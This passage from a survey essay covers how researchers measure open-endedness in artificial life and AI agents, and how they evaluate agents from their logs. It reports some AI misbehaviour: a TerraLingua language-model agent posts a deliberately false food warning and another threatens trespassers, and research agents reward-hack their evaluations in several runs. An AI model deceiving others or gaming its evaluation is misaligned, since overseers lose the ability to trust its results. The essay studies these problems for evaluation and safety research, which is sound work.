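A robot that keeps relearning the same two kitchen layouts would show plenty of change but no novelty, because it repeats itself. The evaluator finds informative sites by disabling each position in a genome and counting those whose loss lowers fitness. The ecology metric is Shannon entropy, which is high when many types coexist in similar numbers. Four equally common types give 2 bits, while one type with 97% of the population and three with 1% each give 0.24 bits.

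In a test with strings of 20 bits, complexity rose to its limit of 20. Penalizing organisms for resembling one another increased the change and ecology scores but not the novelty score, so the population was probably cycling through genomes it had already found. Only a high mutation rate still reliably produced novelty at the end, because chance kept new lineages alive long enough to pass the filter. The strings produced at that rate were less complex than the others, so the novelty score alone would have been misleading.

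In Avida, a world of self-copying programs, the programs became more complex at first and then simpler when replication was their only task, because efficient copying favoured short code. When the environment rewarded nine kinds of logical operation, complexity was still rising at the end of the experiment. However, if a genome contains a backup for some function, the complexity measure counts neither copy, because disabling either one does no harm. Fragile designs can therefore seem more complex than robust ones.

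### Counting challenges that a system creates and then solves

In 2020, Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and colleagues introduced Enhanced POET, which applies this kind of counting to agents that learn. It generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker while training agents on them, and sometimes moves an agent from one course to another. Its measure is ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved.

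A course must meet two conditions to count toward ANNECS. First, when the system creates it, it must be neither too easy nor too hard, judged against all the agents the run has produced so far, including retired ones. Second, some agent in the system must later solve it. For example, if the system generates ten courses, of which three are already easy for an earlier agent and four others remain unsolved, ANNECS goes up by three.

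With this count, the evidence that a new course matters is an agent solving it, rather than the course persisting. A generator can't raise the count by producing impossible courses or easy variations on old ones. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the count levelled off for the original POET but was still rising for Enhanced POET when the run ended.

ANNECS is useful for evaluating learning agents because it records competence as well as variety. But the designers fix what "solved" means, a criticism that *TerraLingua* (2026) makes of POET. The system also chooses its own courses, so a walker that has mastered a thousand of them may never have encountered the one its owner needs. ANNECS contains no hidden tasks that would reveal this.

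### Kinds of thing that nobody thought to count

All these measures require someone to decide beforehand what to count. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* that researchers can gather statistics only on kinds of entity they have specified, but an open-ended system may invent new kinds. For example, an evaluator who counts only a robot's new ways of grasping will not notice when it starts leaving notes for itself.

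Bedau and colleagues recognized this problem in 1998 and replied that an innovation at one level usually leaves traces at others. Someone who counted only cell types, for example, would still see a burst of activity when multicellular life appeared. This answer is reasonable for biology, where the traces are large and scientists know in hindsight what to look for. It is less reassuring for a new system, because an evaluator who sees a burst still has to work out what caused it, and one who sees none might be counting at the wrong level.

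Researchers often postpone the problem by defining an enormous space of possible entities and starting the system in a small corner of it. The system can then produce novelty until it fills the space. Packard and colleagues describe a study of patents that took another approach. A learning algorithm identified clusters of technologies as the data came in, so nobody had to list the components in advance. However, the algorithm could not detect inventions that nobody had patented.

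In *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* (2024), Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham argue that trying to quantify open-endedness "misses the point" and that researchers should concentrate on the mechanisms that produce it. Their reasoning is that any measure depends on a model of how the system behaves, and an open-ended system will eventually move outside that model, and therefore outside the measure. On this view, observers have to keep revising what they look for as the system changes. They illustrate the argument by applying several measures to eight long runs of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which strings of symbols act as programs.

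No fixed list of components can be final, but measuring can still be useful, because a measure can be informative until the system outgrows it, which may take a long time. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Edward Hughes and colleagues hold that quantifying open-endedness is both possible and important, and they define it by what an observer can learn.

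The same objection applies to more recent metrics. In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) criticize activity statistics for fixing components arbitrarily and ignoring that a component can acquire a new function. They also say that some MODES measures make sense only in Avida, which is too strong given the tests on bit strings. Their own metric is high when a system settles into one repeating pattern after another, and zero when it stays in one pattern or produces pure noise. But their implementation also fixes the possible states in advance, and they accept that the metric can't capture events that change which variables matter.

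### A simple system said to meet every requirement

In 2019 Arend Hintze presented a deliberately simple model. Each agent starts at the centre of a grid and follows a genome whose only instructions are left, right and forward. It earns points for every square it crosses, and more if few other agents cross the same square.

The genomes' complexity, measured by compressed file size, grew exponentially, and genomes from separate runs grew steadily more different from each other. Hintze claimed that the model met all the requirements earlier papers had proposed for open-ended evolution. Yet its agents only wander along longer and longer paths. Hintze concluded that the field needs better definitions of complexity and diversity, and should stop pursuing open-endedness for its own sake.

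Hintze used Taylor's requirements, among others, but Taylor disputes that the model meets them and rejects the conclusion. Reaching some level of complexity is a different goal from continuing to innovate. Tierra reached some complexity but then stopped innovating, which prompted the research.

Taylor distinguishes between exploring the forms already open to a system and discovering a "door-opening" form that makes new kinds possible. Hintze's agents only explore, because each gene directly encodes one movement and their world has no physics through which a combination of genes could have any other effect. Taylor contrasts this with creatures in simulated worlds that have physics, where the same genes can produce effects that nobody wrote into them.

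Taylor explains persuasively why the model is dull, and Packard and colleagues agree that its diversity is trivial. But Hintze's complaint about the measures still stands. File size and differences between genomes rose without limit in a system that everyone involved finds uninteresting. Taylor offers no measure that would have identified the problem, so a person still has to judge when a change opens up new possibilities.

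Later work has tried to make the criteria more exact. *A Procedure for Testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, 2024) sets out steps for testing whether a system keeps generating interesting new kinds of entities and interactions. The hardest remaining challenge it identifies is making complexity grow faster as the world gets bigger. In Geb, according to Packard and colleagues, the greatest complexity of any individual grows only with the logarithm of the size limits, so each further step in complexity requires multiplying those limits.

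### Language-model agents that leave things behind

*TerraLingua*, by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, applies similar ideas to a population of language-model agents. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid, where they gather food, exchange messages, reproduce and die after at most 100 steps. They can also write artifacts, which are short texts that stay in the world for others to read, edit or destroy. The underlying model never changes, so anything the population accumulates must be in these texts.

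Another language model, the AI Anthropologist, reads the logs afterwards instead of counting fixed components. It scores each artifact from 0 to 5 for novelty compared with everything already written in that run, and the researchers average five such scores. It also traces which earlier artifacts influenced each new one to build a family tree. Separate formulas measure the complexity of the text. This method can detect a new kind of artifact without a predefined category, which partly answers the objection about naming entities in advance. However, the measure of novelty now depends on one model's judgement.

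The table shows averages over five runs for four of the eight conditions. Core has scarce food and minimal guidance. Creative adds a prompt urging the agents to be inventive, and Abundance gives them plenty of food and a longer memory. In Inert, the agents can write artifacts but not read them.

| Condition | Steps the population lasted | Artifacts per agent | Share of highly novel artifacts | Complexity score |
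|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 1,671 | 5.31 | 0.21% | 0.68 |
| Creative | 108 | 9.62 | 0.19% | 0.73 |
| Abundance | 419 | 3.70 | 1.06% | 0.63 |
| Inert | 2,251 | 3.29 | 0.12% | 0.60 |

Abundance had five times Core's share of highly novel artifacts, but its agents built less on earlier work. The longest chains of influence averaged 102 artifacts in Abundance and 175 in Core. The researchers conclude that novelty must come with persistence, deep lineages and rising complexity, because noise is also novel. They judge that Core meets all four criteria.

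The joint standard is an improvement, but these numbers are weak evidence for the verdict. Each artifact's novelty is judged against everything written before it, so novelty gets harder the longer a population lives, and Core's population lasted four times as long as Abundance's. The Creative agents rarely reproduced, so their five runs produced only about a thousand artifacts, and 0.19% of those is two. Lineages in Inert had to be shallow because agents could not read anything to build on. No run exceeded 3,000 steps, or about 30 lifetimes, which is too short to show that a process continues indefinitely.

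### What a high score says about usefulness and safety

The Creative agents wrote the most complex artifacts and the largest number per agent, but they neglected to eat and their populations died out after little more than one lifetime. An evaluator would not have detected this from any of the novelty or complexity scores.

Activity statistics measure usefulness only for survival inside the system. A parasite that spreads for a million steps accumulates as much activity as anything else that lasts that long. The first species to dominate Geb turned in circles while trying to mate with and kill whatever was in front of it, and its genes persisted because this behavior worked. For a household robot, a habit of hiding broken glasses would add to the count, as would a new way of descaling kettles, as long as the robot kept using them.

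In *TerraLingua*, one agent posted a false warning that the south had little food, and wrote in its recorded reasoning that it wanted to mislead the others and keep a clear path for itself. Another threatened trespassers with a marker that read "This area is under my control". The marker scored 4.8 out of 5 for novelty, while a reminder to note hazards near food scored 0.4. The scores measure novelty correctly, since the reminder resembled many earlier texts, but an evaluator who used them to select the better population would favour the threat. Abundance had a larger share of highly novel artifacts, and also the most aggression and displays of dominance within communities.

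A safety evaluator can still use these counts to decide when to test again. If a robot's new activity has been at zero for months, earlier tests may still cover what it does, as long as the evaluator is counting the right things. If new skills keep appearing and lasting, those tests cover less and less of its behaviour. The counts don't show what the new skills are for, and finding out may get harder as they accumulate. Channon reports that in Geb it became impossible in practice to understand or even identify new behaviours as they emerged.

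## Defining open-endedness by what an observer or a learner gains

Activity statistics and the MODES measures require someone to first decide which components to count. Some researchers avoid that decision by asking how much an observer can learn from watching a system, or how much an agent must learn to keep improving.

### Surprises that make sense afterwards

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes and colleagues imagine an observer who watches a system's outputs and tries to predict later ones. An output could be an aircraft design, a strategy for a game or a robot's behaviour on a given day. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting output *T* after seeing the first *t* outputs, and let E be the average over any randomness. The system is open-ended to that observer if it meets two conditions:

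novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T′* > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

learnability: for every *T* and all *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

The simplest error that satisfies both is *T* − *t*, the number of steps the observer has to look ahead.

| Outputs seen so far | Error for output 5 | Error for output 6 | Error for output 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
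| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors increase along each row, so an observer who stops watching will always find some later output harder to predict. They decrease down each column, so an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting any given output. Counting to ever higher numbers can pass Sigaud and colleagues' test, but it fails this one once the observer has worked out the rule, because every later number is then equally easy to predict.

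Hughes and colleagues apply the definition to a television that shows random noise. The observer gradually learns how the pixels are distributed. By the paper's own inequality, the noise is never novel, because every frame comes from the same distribution and so, whenever the observer stops watching, frame 1,000 is no harder to predict than frame 10. Hughes and colleagues instead conclude that the noise loses its novelty once the observer has nothing left to learn. If somebody keeps switching the television to unrelated random channels, the observer may go on being surprised, but the sequence is not learnable because knowing the old channels doesn't help to predict the next one.

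A game-playing program can count as open-ended during training but not afterwards. As AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained, it produced a series of improving strategies. Expert players found its moves surprising and improved by studying them, yet later versions could still beat these players. Once training ends, the strategy stops changing, so next year's games are no harder to predict than this year's, however well the program plays. Surprises can also dwindle during training. AdA, a DeepMind agent that practised on 25 billion variants of tasks in a simulated world, began to level off after about a month. Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended, with a time horizon of one month.

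A scientific literature comes closest to the ideal. Hughes and colleagues imagine a research student reading another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading each paper makes the ones that build on it easier to predict. The student's choice of error measure determines which features of the papers matter, so the student can ignore details such as the font. The student must choose the measure before seeing the papers. Otherwise, anyone could call a set of papers open-ended without reading them, by imagining a more interesting line of research.

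The inequalities are too weak for practical use because they set no minimum size for a surprise. The error could go from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 and keep rising forever without reaching 1. They are also too strict, since learnability fails if one extra day of watching ever makes a prediction worse on average. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version in which the error only has to be unlikely to rise.

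Novelty and learnability do not guarantee coverage. Researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. A system can therefore surprise and teach experts for a long time and still have an elementary weakness.

### Whose surprise counts

The same system can be open-ended to one observer and not to another. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse cannot learn from the designs, an engineering student finds them surprising and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new. An oracle that knew how to play Go perfectly and tracked only how well AlphaZero did against it would see no novelty at any stage of training. An average player would be surprised early on, but would stop learning once AlphaZero's style became too strange to imitate.

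Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer's memory. Someone who reads Wikipedia articles in order of difficulty may find them open-ended for years, then forget what a derivative is and be unable to follow the article on the chain rule. More reading no longer improves that person's predictions, even though the articles have not changed.

Stepney and Hickinbotham doubt that anyone can quantify open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues reply that it becomes measurable once the evaluator specifies the observer. The evaluator could ask people to predict or rate the outputs, use a language model as judge, or train a prediction algorithm on the outputs as they arrive. This answers the doubt only in part, because a different observer may give a different verdict. A robot might surprise its owner every month but not its manufacturer, who knows how it chooses what to practise.

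Hughes and colleagues suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions came to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that weighs every computable explanation of the data. No computer can carry out this method exactly, and agreement could take longer than any evaluation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) instead defines a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, separate from the random part. This could make "learnable to this observer" more precise, although the measure does not reflect whether the structure is useful for any particular task.

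### An image model as the observer

In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the human observer with a neural network. They mainly used CLIP, which learned from images and captions on the internet. CLIP converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar embeddings to images with similar content. They assumed that an image new to CLIP will usually look new to a person.

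Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, write the score for the frame at time *T* as

1 − the highest similarity between frame *T* and any earlier frame

where identical embeddings have a similarity of 1. If a frame's similarities to the three frames before it are 0.90, 0.97 and 0.85, its score is 0.03. The closest match counts even if it occurred long ago, so a simulation that returns to an old pattern gains nothing. Kumar and colleagues rank whole simulations by an equivalent measure averaged over time.

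They applied it to all 262,144 rules in a family of cellular automata, grids in which each cell lives or dies according to its own state and its number of living neighbours. The family includes Conway's Game of Life, known for producing complex patterns from simple rules. The highest-scoring rules produced patterns that neither settled down nor exploded. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5%, which is encouraging, but that group contains about 13,000 rules. Kumar and colleagues also show that the patterns from a rule chosen with CLIP keep moving to new places in CLIP's space, while those from a rule chosen by comparing raw pixels converge. That comparison favours CLIP, because CLIP was used both to choose the first rule and to measure the results.

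The score rewards visible change and has no term for learnability. A slideshow of unrelated photographs would score high, although nobody could use the earlier pictures to predict the next. Kumar and colleagues excluded neural cellular automata, a more flexible kind of simulation, from this search because they suspected the results might lack meaningful structure.

A simulation can also do something remarkable without looking new. In *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram*, Yin (2026) tested the same 262,144 rules for patterns that make more and more copies of themselves and found them in 20,152. A grid that fills with copies of one pattern soon looks repetitive, so it could get a low embedding score even though Yin regards self-replication as a basic sign of life.

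The score can also miss a new skill because it compares single images. Suppose a robot that can open a drawer later learns to close it. Closing moves the drawer through the same positions in reverse, so almost every frame resembles an earlier one.

Baid and colleagues compared two versions of a system in which a second model watches a simulation and proposes a target in words for the next one, such as a cluster of microbes. In one version, each new simulation had to match only the latest target. In the other, it had to match the whole sequence of targets so far. The average scores were 0.052 and 0.049, a gap of about one standard error, but the two versions looked quite different to a person. The first jumped between unrelated forms, while the second often developed one form into the next. The score doesn't measure this difference because it compares frames only within a single simulation.

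An embedding score also cannot show that a simulation will produce novelty forever. An embedding space can hold only a finite number of images that all differ from one another by at least some fixed amount, so no simulation can score above, say, 0.05 on every frame forever. This limit comes from the image model rather than the simulation, and it may be far beyond the length of any practical run.

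### How much an agent must know to do better

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, define open-endedness by what the learner gains rather than what an observer gains. They object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without learning anything that improves its performance. They call an environment open-ended if an agent in it can keep improving, but only by continually acquiring useful information.

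They work this out for bandits, the simplest setting in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step, the agent picks one action, called an arm, and receives a reward whose average it doesn't know at first. Its choice doesn't affect the situation it faces next.

Let *θ* stand for the unknown facts about the environment and *A* for the chosen action. The mutual information *I*(*θ*; *A*) measures how strongly the choice depends on those facts. It is zero if the agent picks blindly. Zhu and Van Roy define the bit-equivalent of an expected reward *ρ* as

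*B*(*ρ*) = the smallest *I*(*θ*; *A*) among all ways of choosing *A* that earn at least *ρ* on average

The bit-equivalent of a reward is the least an agent must know about its environment, on average, to earn that reward. Despite the name, Zhu and Van Roy measure it in nats (about 1.44 bits each). To assess an agent over *T* steps, they average the bit-equivalents of its expected reward at each step. The environment is open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to *T*, and any agent that does so is an open-ended learner.

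A bandit with finitely many arms never meets this definition of open-endedness. Suppose a robot chooses among 1,000 recipes. It may learn a great deal about each one, but it can use this knowledge only to pick a recipe, and a choice among |*A*| options can carry at most log |*A*| nats. For 1,000 recipes, that is 6.9 nats, or about 10 bits. Further learning cannot raise the bit-equivalent above this ceiling, and doubling the number of recipes raises the ceiling by only 0.7 nats.

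The total amount of information an agent gathers can therefore be misleading. If a recipe's quality is a real number and one taste reveals it exactly, the robot gains infinitely many nats, but nearly all of them describe decimal places that don't affect what it should cook.

Having infinitely many arms isn't enough either. If the arms' average rewards are independent draws from one distribution, the agent has tried at most *T* arms after *T* steps and can't tell the rest apart. Its average bit-equivalent is at most log *T*, which is only 13.8 nats after a million steps.

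### The insatiable bandit

Zhu and Van Roy then construct a bandit that passes. It is like an endless row of switches, each with a fixed hidden value drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. At each step, the agent turns on any finite set of switches and receives the sum of their values plus noise. Only about 16% of the switches have positive values, so turning on switches at random loses 1 per switch on average.

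An agent that knew the values of the first 100 switches could turn on only the good ones and earn 8.3 on average. To earn more, it would have to find good switches further along the row. Zhu and Van Roy prove that each unit of expected reward requires at least 2 nats of information, so a reward of 8.3 requires at least 17. Unlike the recipes, the switches never run out, and each new one the agent learns about can add to its reward.

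Standard methods such as Thompson sampling fail here. A Thompson sampling agent draws a plausible value for every unknown from its current beliefs, then acts as if those values were correct. About 16% of the values it draws for untried switches are positive, so it would try to turn on infinitely many switches, most of them bad. If the designer restricts the agent to the first 100 switches, the agent can learn them well, but its bit-equivalent can never exceed 100 × log 2, or 69 nats.

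Zhu and Van Roy solve this by widening the restriction over time. Their agent works in periods that double in length, and the number of switches it considers grows in proportion. It therefore has time to learn about the current switches before considering more, and its average bit-equivalent grows linearly. The designer still has to set this schedule, which Zhu and Van Roy list as a limitation.

An agent can be an open-ended learner even when its rewards are bounded. In one variant, the total value of the chosen switches determines a probability of success between 0 and 1. Learning can still be open-ended because the minimum information that Zhu and Van Roy prove necessary rises by 4.6 nats each time the failure rate falls to a tenth of its previous level. But a robot's owner will hardly notice an improvement from 99.99% to 99.999% success. The bit-equivalent measures how much information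 an improvement requires, which may have little to do with how much anyone values it.

### Novelty or improvement?

Suppose a robot folds napkins into increasingly elaborate shapes, each building on earlier ones. A guest who watches it learns to predict the next shape but can never predict the shapes it will fold a year later. The robot is open-ended to that guest under Hughes and colleagues' definition. If the robot's owner rewards only clean dishes, folding napkins adds nothing to its open-endedness under Zhu and Van Roy's definition.

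Hughes and colleagues could only partly answer Zhu and Van Roy's objection by saying that the observer may choose to predict performance alone, as the Go oracle does. The inequality would then require the results to become harder to predict, and a program could meet that requirement by getting worse in unexpected ways. So an evaluator who wants to claim that an agent is improving still has to measure improvement.

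Zhu and Van Roy, however, can measure improvement only because they assume a reward function, which designers lack when they don't know an agent's tasks. Their definition replaces the list of components with a reward function that must also be chosen in advance. It keeps the standard of success fixed, whereas *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) examines whether a system can revise its own concepts, search space and criteria for evaluation. For an agent with unknown tasks, the observer-based definition is easier to apply but supports a weaker conclusion.

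### What a real robot would require

To apply Hughes and colleagues' definition to a household robot, an evaluator would have to specify the kind of output, the observer, the error measure and the period. For example, a reviewer could study the robot until January, forecast its behaviour in June and December, and then forecast the same two months again in April. If the January forecasts are less accurate for December than for June, that is evidence of novelty. If the April forecasts are more accurate than the January ones, that is evidence of learnability.

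The inequalities concern averages, so one robot's history is not enough. Hughes and colleagues suggest averaging over identical copies of the system, but robots in different homes soon diverge. The evaluator would also have to separate changes in the robot from changes in the household, because a new baby could make December hard to predict even if the robot had learned nothing.

The observer should also have no influence on the robot. *TerraLingua* kept its AI Anthropologist outside the simulation for this reason. If designers feed an observer's scores back into training, the robot may learn to produce whatever surprises that observer.

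An embedding score would need much less labour, but would require cameras that capture what matters and a model that interprets video as well as single frames. The evaluator would still need a separate measure of whether the robot can do anything useful with its new behaviour.

The bit-equivalent is furthest from practical use. Zhu and Van Roy have defined it only for bandits, whereas a kitchen changes both by itself and through the robot's actions. An evaluator would need to extend the theory and specify a reward function covering all the robot's work, a probability distribution over the homes it might enter, and a finite time horizon. The horizon would have to be finite because a robot with fixed memory can store only finitely many policies, so the argument about 1,000 recipes would eventually apply to it as well.

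None of these measurements would show that the robot is safe. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) apply the novelty condition to agents built on language models. They point out that some later outputs will always be harder to foresee, so a safety judgement made today may not hold for them. They also acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not show whether an agent is aligned, which must be measured separately.

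Learnability gives evaluators a reason to keep watching, because a reviewer who has followed the robot until November can predict what it will do in December better than one who stopped in January. But Hughes and colleagues warn that a system's outputs may become too complex for people to learn from. By their definition, the system then stops being open-ended to those people, just as it would if it stopped producing anything new. Evaluators should therefore report novelty and learnability separately. A loss of novelty probably means the robot has stalled, while a loss of learnability alone may mean its reviewers no longer understand it well enough to supervise it.

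## Assessing an agent from its records when there is no answer key

A robot that has spent a year learning in a kitchen leaves a long record of what it observed, did and noted down. Nobody wrote a list of the skills it should have learned, so an evaluator has nothing to mark the record against. The evaluator can ask what the robot has learned to do, whether its conclusions follow from what it observed, and which goals would explain its behaviour. Researchers have developed most methods for answering these questions on agents that use language models, because those agents record their actions and often their reasoning as text.

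### One model looks for another's skills

When a new chatbot comes out, people try whatever they can think of and see what it gets wrong. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) automated this in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*. One model, the scientist, invents tasks for another, the subject, and the same model can play both roles.

The scientist keeps an archive of tasks, starting with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. In each round it receives a random sample of the archive and writes a new family of tasks as a short program, with specific examples, instructions and a method of scoring. It checks how easily the subject handles these tasks, then adjusts their difficulty. It then compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The subject attempts each surviving task several times. The system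 records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure mode if it consistently fails.

With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters, at about $0.10 per task. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues, but when told to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize them and replace "dog" with "cat", it didn't replace "dog". About 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new at the end, so the search had not run out of new tasks.

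Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on the answers mostly matched the automatic scores, with an F1 of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic judge scored answers slightly too high, and it agreed with the reviewers less on very difficult tasks. One of the successes Lu and colleagues chose to display suggests how errors get through. The task described a solid object by its front, side and top views. Taken literally, the views give the object two different heights, 7 units from the front and 5 from the side. GPT-4o answered that it was a pyramid and gave its height as both 3 and 5.

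The results also depend heavily on the scientist. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 took over that role, with GPT-4o still the subject, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 tasks in 46 clusters, including quantum-inspired biology and languages for imaginary species. Part of the increase may come from a looser standard, because the scientist also decides what counts as new. Either way, the subject was the same, so the number of discovered tasks measures the scientist at least as much as the subject. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists, which widens the search but still misses any skill that none of them proposes. Their experiments also covered only written tasks with a single reply.

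Later systems choose tasks more systematically. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) has language models divide mathematics into 78 capabilities, with over 8,500 tasks, and uses the results so far to choose which capability to test next. Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, develop tasks and models together. They create new models by merging old ones, and make each task harder or easier depending on how many current models pass it. They discard tasks that no model can solve, which removes impossible tasks but also any evidence of a skill that all the models lack.

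### Telling a habit from an accident

An agent that fails to deliver a report may have been unable to do the calculation, or it may have finished it and stopped without saving the file. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's record to tell these cases apart, then tests whether that diagnosis is correct. It builds on *ProbeLLM* (2026), which groups a model's individual errors into broader failure modes.

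For each failure, a language model reads the record and proposes a cause. The system then builds sibling tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change everything else. If the agent forgot to save its analysis of a spreadsheet, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the answer. The mistake counts as the agent's behaviour if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the siblings, with a minimum of three.

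Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and harness, and tested 119 explanations on sibling tasks. Of these, 25 had too few siblings for a verdict. Among the other 94, the mistake never recurred in 48 cases, recurred occasionally in 26 and met the criterion in 20. A plausible explanation of a single record is therefore weak evidence of a lasting trait, although a sibling task can also fail to reproduce a mistake because the proposed trigger was wrong.

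Many of the generated tests were faulty too. Of 1,451 attempts to build one, automatic checks rejected 349 and a model acting as reviewer rejected another 638, or 68% in total. The most common fault, found in 565 attempts, was a shortcut that earned full marks without the intended work. The people who reviewed Lu and colleagues' tasks saw the instructions and answers but not the scoring program, so they could easily have missed such faults.

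Evaluators can also estimate how much their search has missed. If 100 of 1,000 sessions each show a type of failure seen in no other session, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next session will show a new type is 100/1,000, or 10%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces an upper limit on this chance that stays valid even if the developer checks it after every session and stops testing as soon as the limit is low enough.

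Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 records of real coding sessions, in which they had identified 538 types of failure. The chance of encountering a new type started at about 15%. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that this chance had fallen below 10%. The calculation requires an agent that stays the same and test sessions that resemble future use or differ from it in a known way. Neither condition holds for a robot that keeps learning and whose owners keep thinking of new jobs for it. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the calculated limit counts a rare disaster the same as any other rare failure.

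### From a log to a graph to a score

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji et al., 2026) evaluates research agents from existing logs, without new tasks. Such an agent might try to improve a chip design whose best version nobody knows. The evaluation checks whether the agent's claims follow from the experiments it ran, rather than how good the design is.

A program divides the log into steps, each with an action, the resulting observation and any notes the agent wrote. A separate file lists the rules of the task. A language model then reads five steps at a time and writes two kinds of cards. Act cards describe what the agent did, such as checking an expectation or revising earlier work. Proposition cards contain what it stated, such as a belief, a prediction or an assumption. Every card must quote the log word for word, and a program deletes any card whose quotation doesn't appear in the log.

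Next, the language model answers narrow questions about the cards, such as whether a given check tests a given prediction. It answers each question three times, and the majority answer is used. A program then links the cards into a graph. Every proposition starts as untested and becomes supported or contradicted as results come in.

Only the result of an executed action can support or contradict a claim. A robot that writes "vinegar removes limescale" would get no credit until it had tried vinegar on a kettle and looked at the result. Repeating the claim or citing its own earlier notes would earn no credit. This rule is meant to stop agents from raising their scores by writing more hypotheses.

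Most scores then follow from one formula:

score = opportunities taken / opportunities offered

In one run, 33 of the agent's 59 checks changed the status of a claim it had made, for a score of 0.56. The agent also launched 62 experiments, and for 30 of them it read the result and reached a verdict that it did not later withdraw, for a score of 0.48. The experiment score is the average of these two, 0.52. The agent also dealt properly with all three contradictions of its ideas, but it got no revision score because Shi and colleagues require at least five opportunities. A third score, for evidence, covers whether the agent's beliefs rest on results it has seen.

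The fourth score covers reward hacking, or raising one's result by manipulating the evaluation, for example by training on the test questions. An agent with *k* instances of reward hacking scores 1/(1 + *k*), so one instance gives a score of 0.5 and three give 0.25. If the formula divided the count by the length of the run, a single hack in a long run would barely lower the score.

### What 119 research runs showed

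Shi and colleagues applied this to 119 existing runs on 12 tasks. Agents trained a small language model to do well on one of six tests in 91 runs, optimized chip designs in 20, and tried to beat a record for training a language model quickly in 8.

Shi and colleagues could check the agents' verdicts where the benchmark had recorded each experiment's true result. In the speed contest, 16% of the experiments that agents called improvements had actually beaten the best result so far, and in chip design 29% had. Chip design experiments that agents called improvements were no more likely to be real improvements than those on which the agent gave no verdict, 31% of which had beaten the best result. In the speed contest, 60% of follow-up experiments built on an improvement that wasn't real, mostly because random variation between identical runs was larger than the effect of most changes.

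These percentages come from 16 of the 119 runs, and they may be somewhat harsh, since an agent could call a result an improvement because it beat the previous attempt rather than the best one. Calculating them also required the true results, because the graph alone can show that an agent ran an experiment and read the outcome, but not that the outcome was a fluke.

Auditors had independently examined 90 of the 91 model-training runs for cheating and found it in 11. The reward-hacking score flagged 10 of these and missed one in which the relevant script never appeared in the log. It also flagged 13 runs in which the auditors had not found cheating. Some of these may still be real violations, because the auditors looked only for test questions in the training data and for forbidden models, while the score covers more rules, such as the one against rerunning an experiment and keeping the luckiest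 result.

How often agents cheated depended strongly on the task. The score flagged 10 of the 14 runs targeting a test of calling software functions, but none of the 15 targeting a mathematics contest. An evaluator who saw only the mathematics runs would have concluded that every model was honest. Working habits, such as stating a hypothesis before testing it, depended more on the model behind the agent than on the task. In the median case, differences between models explained 43% of the variation between runs, and differences between tasks explained 7%. Habits that depend little on the task would be easier to predict on unknown tasks, but all these runs involved training the same small language model, so the tasks may have been too similar to change an agent's habits.

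### How far to trust the scores

The table shows the average difference between two scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second row comes from 12 chip-design records and the others from the model-training runs.

| What differs | Evidence | Experiment | Revision | No reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same record, same judge) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| The judge model | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
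| The run (same agent and task) | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| The agent's model | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Shi and colleagues summarize the first two rows as median differences of 0.04 and 0.08 and conclude that the scores are stable. The experiment score supports this conclusion because it varies far more between models than between scorings, but the evidence score does not, because changing the judge affected it about as much as changing the agent. Evaluators should therefore use the same judge throughout a comparison and run each agent several times.

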